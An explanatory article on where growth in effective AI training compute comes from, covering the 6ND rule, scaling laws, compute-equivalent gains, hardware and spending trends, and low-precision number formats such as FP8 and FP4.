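# Algorithms, Number Formats and Hardware: Where Gains in Effective Training Compute Come From

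## What effective compute means and how it is divided

Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train an AI model, multiplied by a factor for how efficiently their methods turn those operations into performance. Developers can double it by training with twice as many operations or by finding a way to get the same result from half as many. Researchers use it to put chips, money, engineering and algorithms on one scale and estimate how much of the growth came from each.

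### Training and its cost in operations

A language model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. To train a model, developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run it through the formula in batches. In the forward pass, the formula gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how little probability went to the tokens that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In the backward pass, the computer works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and a procedure called the optimiser then changes each one slightly in that direction. Developers repeat these steps over up to tens of trillions of tokens.

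Almost all of the work in training a model consists of multiplications and additions, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

A simple rule gives the total for most language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, since one set of multiplications carries the error back through the layers and another works out the change to each parameter. That adds four, so with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens:

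$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

In its guidelines for AI providers, the European Commission (2025) applies the rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The rule is for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some blocks of parameters are active for a given token, and $N$ should count only those. The rule also leaves out part of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones and needs more computation as texts get longer, but the resulting error can be small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the rule and 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. Kaplan and colleagues left the model's vocabulary tables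 out of $N$, while other researchers include them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) defines a separate compute total for each convention.

### What a scaling law says

More training compute lowers the loss regularly enough that researchers can fit a formula to it. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When they chose the model size well for each compute budget $C$, the loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute, if the formula held that far.

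It can't hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Later formulas therefore include a floor. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from this one, which an earlier team had fitted to the Chinchilla models:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss of the text, the second term is the error due to finite model size, and the third is the error due to finite data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If a developer splits each compute budget sensibly between parameters and tokens, the loss above $E$ falls approximately as a power of compute, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the slope differs between experimental regimes, so a scaling law is a local fit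 rather than a universal theorem.

### Compute-equivalent gain

On a chart of loss against the logarithm of training compute, a better optimiser or cleaner training text shifts the curve to the left. The same compute now gives a lower loss, and the same loss takes less compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the size of this shift, measured as the ratio of the compute needed to reach a given loss before the change to the compute needed after it.

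Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give a recipe for it:

1. Train a model with compute $C$ by the old method and measure its performance.
2. Train with the same $C$, add the improvement, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that the old method would need to match the second result.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

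If 10²⁴ FLOP of training with an improvement gives the same performance as 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without it, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues studied additions made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not be worth five times the compute in general, because extra training helps across many tasks, while a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic.

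Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. In the example, the developer spent 10²⁴ FLOP and has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in units of the old method. Effective compute is always relative to a reference method, so a different reference can give a different number.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate of growth in effective compute in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 25-fold by 2018. Over the same years, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold. They multiplied the two figures to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. The comparison is with scaling up the models of 2012 using more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than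 that". They called this part of their paper speculative, and it does apply a gain measured on one image task to the largest runs in every field. They also thought the 25-fold figure was probably too low.

Many papers use "algorithmic progress" to mean the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argued in February 2026 that "software progress" is a better name, because much of the fall may come from better data. "Algorithmic progress" would then refer only to the part due to architecture, optimiser and training method.

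Ho also notes that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, fits the definition badly. The small model reaches a given performance with far less compute of its own, so the curve shifts left. But the gain comes largely from the larger model, whose training compute is usually left out of the count, and using the frontier's full compute budget for distillation does not produce a model better than those already at the frontier.

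### The accounting identity

The 6ND rule estimates training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. A second method uses the hardware instead, multiplying the number of chips by the run time, the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that peak the run achieves (its utilisation). The European Commission gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the run used about 10²³ FLOP. The two methods should agree for a single run, and Erben and colleagues recommend checking one against the other.

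Only the second method shows where growth in training compute comes from. Splitting the peak speed in two and adding the software gain produces the full identity:

**effective compute = number of chips × run time × peak FLOP/s per chip at a fixed number format × speed-up from the format × utilisation × software efficiency**

| Factor | What raises it | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Spending, or cheaper chips | Hardware |
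| Run time | A decision to train for longer | Hardware (more use of it) |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip, fixed format | Better chip design and manufacture | Hardware |
| Speed-up from the format | Training with fewer bits per number | Both |
| Utilisation | Keeping the chips busy | Both |
| Software efficiency | Better algorithms and data | Software |

A number format is the layout of bits in which a chip stores and multiplies a number. FP16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses eight. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16, and say that FP8 typically doubles the speed. The third factor therefore has to be measured in a fixed format, because comparing an old chip's 16-bit peak with a new chip's 8-bit peak combines the effect of the new chip with the effect of the new format. The format counts as both hardware and software because the chip must have circuits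 for 8-bit multiplication, and developers need a way to train at such low precision without degrading the model.

Utilisation also depends on both hardware and software. Language-model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of peak, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Faster memory, faster links between chips and better code all reduce these delays. A run that does only some of its multiplications in 8 bits won't get the full doubling in speed. An analyst can enter the shortfall as a smaller format speed-up or as lower utilisation, but entering it as both would count it twice.

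Computing power grows both because chips improve and because developers spend more on them, though people often call all of this growth "hardware progress". A company that buys ten times as many of last year's chips has ten times the computing power without any technical progress. Price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar buys at a stated number format, measures the progress alone. Hernandez and Brown roughly separated the two. They used Moore's Law, a rule of thumb for chip improvement, to estimate a gain of 11 times over the seven years to 2019, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over six years. They attributed the rest to spending and parallelisation together, because spending determines how many chips a developer can buy, but making that many chips work usefully on one model takes research.

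### Why the shares are in logarithms

Because the factors multiply, ordinary percentages can't divide up the credit. If a developer doubles the number of chips and quadruples software efficiency, effective compute rises from 1 unit to 8. If the chips are counted first, they add 1 unit and the software adds 6. If the software is counted first, it adds 3 units and the chips add 4. The chips' share of the increase is therefore either one seventh or four sevenths, depending on the order.

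Logarithms remove the problem, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Doubling is one doubling and quadrupling is two, whichever comes first, so the chips get one third and the software two thirds. A factor's log share is

$$\text{log share} = \frac{\log(\text{growth of the factor})}{\log(\text{growth of the whole})}$$

Papers often report trends as doubling times. A quantity that doubles every $T$ months doubles $12/T$ times a year, so it grows by a factor of $2^{12/T}$ annually. The growth of several factors can be combined by adding their doublings per year, but not their doubling times. Ho and colleagues use this rule to combine separate trends for model size and data into one for compute.

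Here is a full case with invented figures:

| Factor | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth a year | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 12 months | 1 | 2.00× | 25% |
| Run time | 48 months | 0.25 | 1.19× | 6.25% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip, fixed format | 24 months | 0.5 | 1.41× | 12.5% |
| Speed-up from the format | 48 months | 0.25 | 1.19× | 6.25% |
| Utilisation | no growth | 0 | 1.00× | 0% |
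| Software efficiency | 6 months | 2 | 4.00× | 50% |
| **Effective compute** | **3 months** | **4** | **16×** | **100%** |

In this invented example, hardware progress accounts for almost 44% of the growth if it includes all of the first three rows, while better chips alone account for 12.5%. Utilisation contributes nothing because it did not change, but it still matters because a lab at 40% leaves more than half of its chips' peak speed unused. Raising utilisation from 40% can contribute a factor of 2.5 at most, whereas the other factors have no such obvious limit.

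By the same arithmetic, the 25-fold software gain in Hernandez and Brown has a log share of about a fifth of the 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, although it looks negligible next to the 300,000-fold increase in physical compute.

### Two ways the identity can mislead

Writing software efficiency as a single number is only correct if the gain is the same at every scale of training. On the chart, the new curve has to run parallel to the old one. Suppose the loss above the floor is $aC^{-p}$ under the old method and $bC^{-q}$ under the new. Setting the two equal gives the gain for someone who used to spend $C$:

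$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1-p/q}$$

With equal exponents, the last term disappears and the gain is constant. If the new method has the steeper slope, the gain keeps growing with compute. With exponents of 0.10 and 0.125, for example, it roughly quadruples for every thousandfold increase. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain as a function of compute and treat any single multiplier as the gain at one level of compute. Their small-scale experiments suggest that some gains do vary in this way. When they do, the factors in the identity are no longer independent. Buying more chips also raises the software term, so how to divide the credit is partly a matter of convention.

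The other difficulty is that operation counts ignore precision. The 6ND rule does not account for the number of bits, and the European Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a run moves from 16-bit to 8-bit multiplication with the same model and data, its FLOP count stays the same, although it may need only about half the chip time. If the developer uses the time saved to train on twice as many tokens, the count doubles, and in a record of training compute that doubling looks the same as buying twice as many chips. Studies that measure software progress in FLOP also miss the gain. Hernandez and Brown list lower precision and better utilisation among the things they left out.

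One could instead weight each operation by the energy it uses. Erben and colleagues try this for BitNet, a design with 1-bit parameters, and on published energy figures the 6 in the 6ND rule would drop to about 0.16. For estimates based on hardware, they advise using the peak speed of the number format used in each phase of training. An analyst who uses the H100's 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run will get about half the true number of operations.

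## Better chips, more chips and longer training runs

Training compute for the largest models has grown four to five times a year since about 2018. Three factors in the identity account for nearly all of that growth: the peak speed of each chip at a fixed number format, the number of chips, and the length of the run. Chips get a little over a third faster each year. Most of the remaining growth comes from spending, as companies have bought far more chips and used them for longer on a single run.

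### What makes a chip faster

A chip's peak speed is the number of arithmetic units on it, times the operations each unit completes per clock cycle, times the number of cycles per second (the clock speed). Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) finds no significant trend in clock speed across 47 chips used in notable machine-learning experiments from 2010 onwards. The gains in peak speed came from fitting more units on each chip and having each unit complete more operations per cycle.

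The number of transistors on these chips doubled about every 2.9 years. Most of the increase came from making transistors smaller, since the chips themselves could not grow much. The machines that print the most advanced circuits can expose at most 858 mm² at a time, and the largest pieces of silicon are already that size. Peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic rose faster than the transistor count, doubling every 2.3 years. On a log scale, extra transistors explain about four fifths of the gain in speed, and the rest came from better use of each transistor.

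Matrix units are the clearest example of using a chip better. An ordinary unit spends part of the chip's area and energy on handling instructions and moving numbers for each small step. A matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a tensor core, spreads that overhead over many operations by multiplying whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. In Epoch AI's chip data, Nvidia's V100 from 2017 performs 31 trillion 16-bit operations a second on its ordinary units and about 120 trillion on its tensor cores, which is about four times as many with the same number of bits.

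A chip can also run more units at once if it draws more power and the cooling system can remove the heat. Nvidia's H100 has a power rating of about 700 watts. Epoch found no clear trend in power ratings across its sample, but its other results imply a slow rise. If speed doubles every 2.3 years and speed per watt doubles every 3.0 years, power per chip must grow by about 7% a year.

### Trends in speed, cost, energy and memory

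For the 2023 study, Epoch fitted exponential trends to peak figures from manufacturers' data sheets. It then refitted the trends on 1,000 random resamples of the data. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 32-bit | 2.3 years (2.1–2.6) | 35% |
| Operations per dollar, 32-bit | 2.1 years (1.6–2.9) | 39% |
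| Speed per watt, 32-bit | 3.0 years (2.7–3.3) | 26% |
| Memory capacity | 4 years (3–6) | 19% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 years (3–5) | 19% |

Epoch's newer chip data, which extend to 2025, show the speed of 16-bit arithmetic rising at almost the same rate, 36% a year, which doubles it every 2.3 years.

The energy figure depends on which chips are in the sample. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the efficiency of leading chips, the only ones it considers, doubles every two years. Energy efficiency enters the identity only indirectly. It matters because a site with a fixed power supply can increase its computing power only by installing chips that do more computation per watt.

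### Why slow memory holds back fast chips

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to or from its main memory each second. Each second, the H100 can move about 3.3 trillion bytes and perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations. To run at full speed, it therefore has to perform about 300 operations for every byte it moves.

Whether it can do so depends on the calculation. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ operations. At two bytes per number, the chip has to read two matrices and write one, which comes to $6n^2$ bytes. The number of operations per byte is then

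$$\frac{2n^3}{6n^2} = \frac{n}{3}$$

so the H100 can only reach its peak when $n$ is about 900 or more. Adding two lists of numbers is much worse, because the chip does one operation for every six bytes and runs at less than a thousandth of its peak speed. Training involves both kinds of work.

Given the trends in the table, the number of operations a chip must do per byte to stay busy doubles every five to six years. Engineers call this the memory wall. A matrix that was large enough to keep an older chip busy may be too small for a newer one, and the new chip then gains less than its data sheet suggests. Number formats with fewer bits help because each number takes up fewer bytes.

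Limited memory capacity also slows training. In 16 bits, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The parameters alone fill more than ten chips, and training requires memory for much else. Developers therefore split a model across many chips, which have to exchange data as they work. Nvidia's own link between H100s carries 900 gigabytes a second, seven times as much as the standard connection but only about a quarter of what the chip's memory can deliver. Links between servers are even slower.

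Buying more chips does not remove the memory wall. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. That growth came mainly from the number of chips bought, so it is a poor measure of the balance between memory and arithmetic on each chip. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on AI chips rose from 52% to 63% between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025.

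### Moore's law and Huang's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the looser claim that the performance of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, grows much faster than that. Epoch AI compared both laws with data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, slightly slower than Moore's law and far slower than Huang's.

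Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things. The table compares Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra (released in August 2025) with the P100 (2016) and the V100 (2017), using Epoch's chip data.

| Comparison | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed, P100 to Blackwell Ultra | 7× | 3.3 years |
| 16-bit speed on matrix units, V100 to Blackwell Ultra | 21× | 1.9 years |
| Best 16-bit speed, P100 to Blackwell Ultra | 119× | 1.4 years |
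| P100 in 32-bit to Blackwell Ultra in 16-bit | 227× | 1.2 years |

With the format and type of unit held fixed, as they are only in the first two rows, 16-bit speed has roughly kept pace with Moore's law. The P100 had no matrix units, so growth measured from its 16-bit speed includes the one-time gain from introducing them. Growth measured from its 32-bit speed also includes a change of format, and comparisons that end in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic show even faster growth. Developers benefit from all of these gains if they can train in the new format. The slow growth in 32-bit speed probably reflects designers' decision to use the chip space for low-precision matrix units.

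The same problem may affect Epoch's 36% trend. Epoch's data lists the H100 at 130 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit column and gives its tensor-core speed, 990 trillion, in a separate column. For Blackwell Ultra, both columns show 2,500 trillion. Some of the measured growth in 16-bit speed may therefore come from a change in what manufacturers report.

### What a dollar buys

A faster chip lowers the cost of computation only if its price has risen less than its speed. Epoch's 2023 estimate of price-performance used launch prices where available and cloud rental prices otherwise. Large buyers negotiate privately, so they may have paid different prices. The chip with the most 32-bit operations per dollar in the sample was a consumer graphics card from AMD, not one of the chips that labs use. Consumer cards often lack the fast links that a large training run needs.

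In August 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of the chips companies actually bought. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the combined speed of all chips sold by the money spent on them:

$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i s_i n_i}{\sum_i p_i n_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the speed of chip model $i$, $p_i$ its price and $n_i$ the number sold. A very cheap chip that few companies buy barely affects the result. The analysis covers 24 chip models and adjusts prices for inflation.

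Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Until mid-2024 it grew by only 6% a year, because most of the money went to the H100 and the closely related H200, whose prices fell slowly. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which accounted for about four fifths of spending by the end of 2025. The data cover only twelve quarters and include one large change of generation, so they are weak evidence for a long-run rate.

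The average also hides large differences between suppliers. In late 2025, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, delivered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times. But Nvidia's prices include its profit, while Epoch based the TPU's price on what Google paid its manufacturing partners, because Google did not sell the chip to outside customers. The gap would probably have been much smaller for an outside buyer.

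Several other choices limit what can be concluded from the 49% figure. Epoch AI used one representative price for most chips and left out the cost of servers. It counted chips when suppliers sold them, which may be well before they were used. It measured speed in theoretical peak bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The trend therefore doesn't strictly hold the number format fixed. Epoch separately estimates that hardware price-performance grows 35% a year over the long run, with an interval of 25% to 47%.

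### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many of the notable models in its database. Across all notable models, training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024. Among frontier models, which Epoch defined as those in the top ten by training compute at release, growth slowed to a factor of 4.2 a year after about 2018, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers available, so researchers could expand quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

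Training compute for language models grew faster at first because they started far behind the frontier. After they caught up around 2020, the compute used to train the ten largest grew about fivefold a year, with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of current estimates updated in November 2026, gives the same rate for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

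The exact growth rate depends on judgement calls, such as which models to include. Two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, used enormous amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them lowers Epoch's estimate of growth in frontier training compute since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

### Splitting the growth into chips, speed and time

To divide up this growth, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to three properties of the training runs behind frontier models since 2018.

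| Factor | Growth a year | Doublings a year | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 0.50 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 0.76 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 0.61 | 33% |
| **Product** | **3.65×** | **1.87** | **100%** |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Multiplying the trends together gives less than the directly measured growth of 4.17 times a year because developers disclose different facts about different models, so each trend is based on a different set of runs. Utilisation may also have contributed a little, but Epoch had only 22 estimates of it and left it out. The share due to the number of chips rises to 48% when the analysis uses the five largest models instead of the ten largest.

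The growth in speed per chip is close to the Moore's Law estimate that Hernandez and Brown used in 2020, which was a gain of 11 times over seven years, or about 1.41 times a year.

Individual training runs have come to use many more chips. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, starts from a Google model trained on 800 GPUs in 2016. In 2024, Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B.

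In a second study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating between 2019 and early 2025. The peak 16-bit speed of these machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with the number of chips and the speed per chip each growing by a factor of 1.6. Speed per chip grew faster than the factor of 1.38 a year that Pilz and colleagues cite for AI chips in general, probably because the owners of the largest machines buy the best chips available.

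Summit, the leading system in 2019, belonged to a US government laboratory and had 27,648 V100s. By March 2025, the leading system was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 H100s and H200s and was more than 50 times as fast. It needed about 300 megawatts of power, compared with Summit's 13.

The performance of these machines grew more slowly than training compute, but longer training runs account for the difference. Pilz and colleagues find that the performance of company-owned systems, measured in the fastest number format each chip supports, grew by a factor of 3.0 a year. Training runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2, the same as Epoch's estimate of yearly growth in training compute for frontier models. The 3.0 figure includes gains from newer number formats, which the 16-bit figure of 2.5 leaves out.

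Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. Government laboratories publish more about their computers than companies do, so the data may be more complete for the early years, when governments owned many of the largest machines.

### How much of the growth is spending

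Measuring growth by the number of chips overstates hardware progress, because better chips also cost more. In the data from Pilz and colleagues, the hardware cost of leading supercomputers grew 1.9 times a year while the number of chips grew 1.6 times. The cost per chip, including its share of the servers and network, therefore rose by about 19% a year. Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in cost shows that speed per dollar grew 1.32 times a year. On a log scale, spending accounts for 70% of the growth in these machines' speed and speed per dollar for 30%, whereas speed per chip accounts for half.

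The same calculation applies to training runs. In Epoch's breakdown, speed per chip and number of chips together grew 2.38 times a year. If price-performance improved 1.35 times a year, spending on the hardware for a run must have grown 1.77 times a year.

| Factor | Growth a year | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Better price-performance | 1.35× | 23% |
| More spending on hardware | 1.77× | 44% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |

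Longer runs also cost money, because chips that are training one model for six months cannot be used for anything else. Counting that cost, about three quarters of the growth in training compute came from devoting more resources to each run, and about a quarter came from chips that deliver more compute for the money. Using the 49% rate from recent chip sales instead would raise the price-performance share to 31%.

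Training costs give a rough check on the table. *Trends in AI* estimates that they grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, while training compute grows by a factor of 5. On a log scale, spending therefore accounts for $\log 3.5 / \log 5$, or 78%, of the growth in compute. The close match with the table is partly luck, since every input is uncertain. Still, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also finds that most of the growth in training compute comes from increased spending.

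### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Developers can only lengthen runs up to a point. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a certain date. It can start early and train for a long time, or start later with better chips and algorithms. If a run has to keep the chips and methods it began with, and these improve at a rate $g$ a year in natural logarithms, a run of length $L$ that ends on the chosen date produces effective compute proportional to

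$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

This is largest when $L = 1/g$. Epoch assumes that software improves by a factor of 3 each year and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35, so $g = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.4$, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch's interval is wide, at 6 to 14 months, mostly because the pace of software progress is uncertain.

Frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer while the other two trends in Epoch's split continued, training compute would grow by a factor of 2.4 a year.

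Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster. The largest sites have grown quickly enough. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record holder in *Trends in AI* is Colossus 2, with capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. A lab also does not need all its chips in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough computing power, according to remarks by its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, transcribed in *GPT 4.5*.

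The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest sites. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so for now their compute can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. Epoch AI warns that this may last only a few years, after which the leading labs' compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

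### Training runs in 2025 and 2026

Up to 2025, the largest known runs stayed close to the trend. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. As of July 2026, the largest run Epoch AI had recorded was still Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known run grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year.

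But the best models no longer always used the most training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern.

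Epoch's explanation is based on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, in which developers train it further on selected tasks. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for the first stage, pre-training, as for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason step by step then made extra post-training very productive. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a lab that spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

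That explains why OpenAI could do better with less compute. Epoch thinks OpenAI chose to use less because it lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Doing so would have required more experiments and training tasks, and competitors were already ahead in coding. Epoch is inferring this from outside the company. OpenAI had published neither figure, and Epoch says its tenfold estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

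Epoch's comparison for GPT-5 covers only the final training run, so it does not show that OpenAI was using less compute overall. OpenAI's projected total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that final runs account for a minority of such spending. Pilz and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, so the machines did not limit those runs.

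Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. Post-training started as such a small part of training compute that developers could multiply it many times while adding little to the total. Once it makes up a large share, tripling it nearly triples the compute for the whole run. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but outsiders cannot check the prediction without a figure for the model's training compute. Such figures are also missing for the other leading closed models of 2026, so the growth rate of 5 times a year is much better supported up to 2025 than after it.

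## How training in 16, 8 and 4 bits works

Developers can get more training out of the same chips by using fewer bits for each number. This increases rounding error, and low-precision training methods exist mainly to stop those errors from ruining a run.

### How a number format uses its bits

A floating-point number has a sign bit, which makes it positive or negative, and two groups of bits for its size. The exponent bits choose a power of two. The mantissa bits choose one of several evenly spaced values between that power of two and the next. If the exponent bits read as the whole number $e$, and the $M$ mantissa bits read as $m$, the value is

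$$\pm\left(1 + \frac{m}{2^{M}}\right) \times 2^{\,e - \text{bias}}$$

The bias is a constant that allows negative powers of two. E4M3, an 8-bit format, has four exponent bits, three mantissa bits and a bias of 7. Its closest match to 0.1 has $e = 3$ and $m = 5$, which gives $1.625 \times 2^{-4}$, or about 0.1016.

More exponent bits widen the range, and more mantissa bits make the steps finer.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest above zero | Step just above 1 | 0.1 becomes |
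|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.00000012 | 0.100000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00098 | 0.09998 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.0078 | 0.1001 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 | 0.0938 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 0.125 | 0.1016 |
| FP4 E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

BF16 is FP32 without the last 16 mantissa bits, so it covers almost the same range in much coarser steps. FP16 has finer steps than BF16 but a far narrower range.

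Engineers at Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed the two FP8 formats in the table in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022). They recommend E4M3 for the forward pass and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range. (A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one number in the model changes.) E4M3 has no code for infinity and uses the bit patterns this frees for ordinary numbers, which raises its largest value from 240 to 448.

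The 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. So software divides each block of numbers by a shared scaling factor before rounding, and the chip multiplies by the same factor afterwards. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's version, uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale in E4M3, which allows values between the powers of two. Because E4M3 has a narrow range, NVFP4 adds one FP32 scale for the whole matrix. Including the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

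### Why fewer bits are faster

A circuit multiplies two mantissas much as a person does long multiplication, by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other. An FP32 mantissa has 24 bits, including the leading 1 that the format does not store, so the circuit needs 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. FP16 needs 121, BF16 needs 64 and E4M3 needs only 16. A designer can therefore fit many more of the smaller multipliers into the same chip area and power.

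The rest of the circuit shrinks less because it has to line up products of different sizes and add them in an accumulator, a register with more bits than the inputs. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) estimates that FP8 units are 50% to 180% less efficient than units for 8-bit integers, depending on the size of the accumulator. The number of bits is therefore only a rough guide to how efficient the hardware is.

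Fewer bits also mean less data to move. The H100's peak speed doubles in 8 bits, so it has to do about 600 operations per byte to reach that peak, instead of 300. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in 8 bits means reading $2n^2$ bytes. The chip usually writes the result in 16 bits, which adds another $2n^2$ bytes and makes the operations per byte $n/2$. The matrices then have to be about 1,200 wide to reach peak speed, compared with 900 in 16 bits. Halving the size of the inputs offsets most, but not all, of the extra demand on memory.

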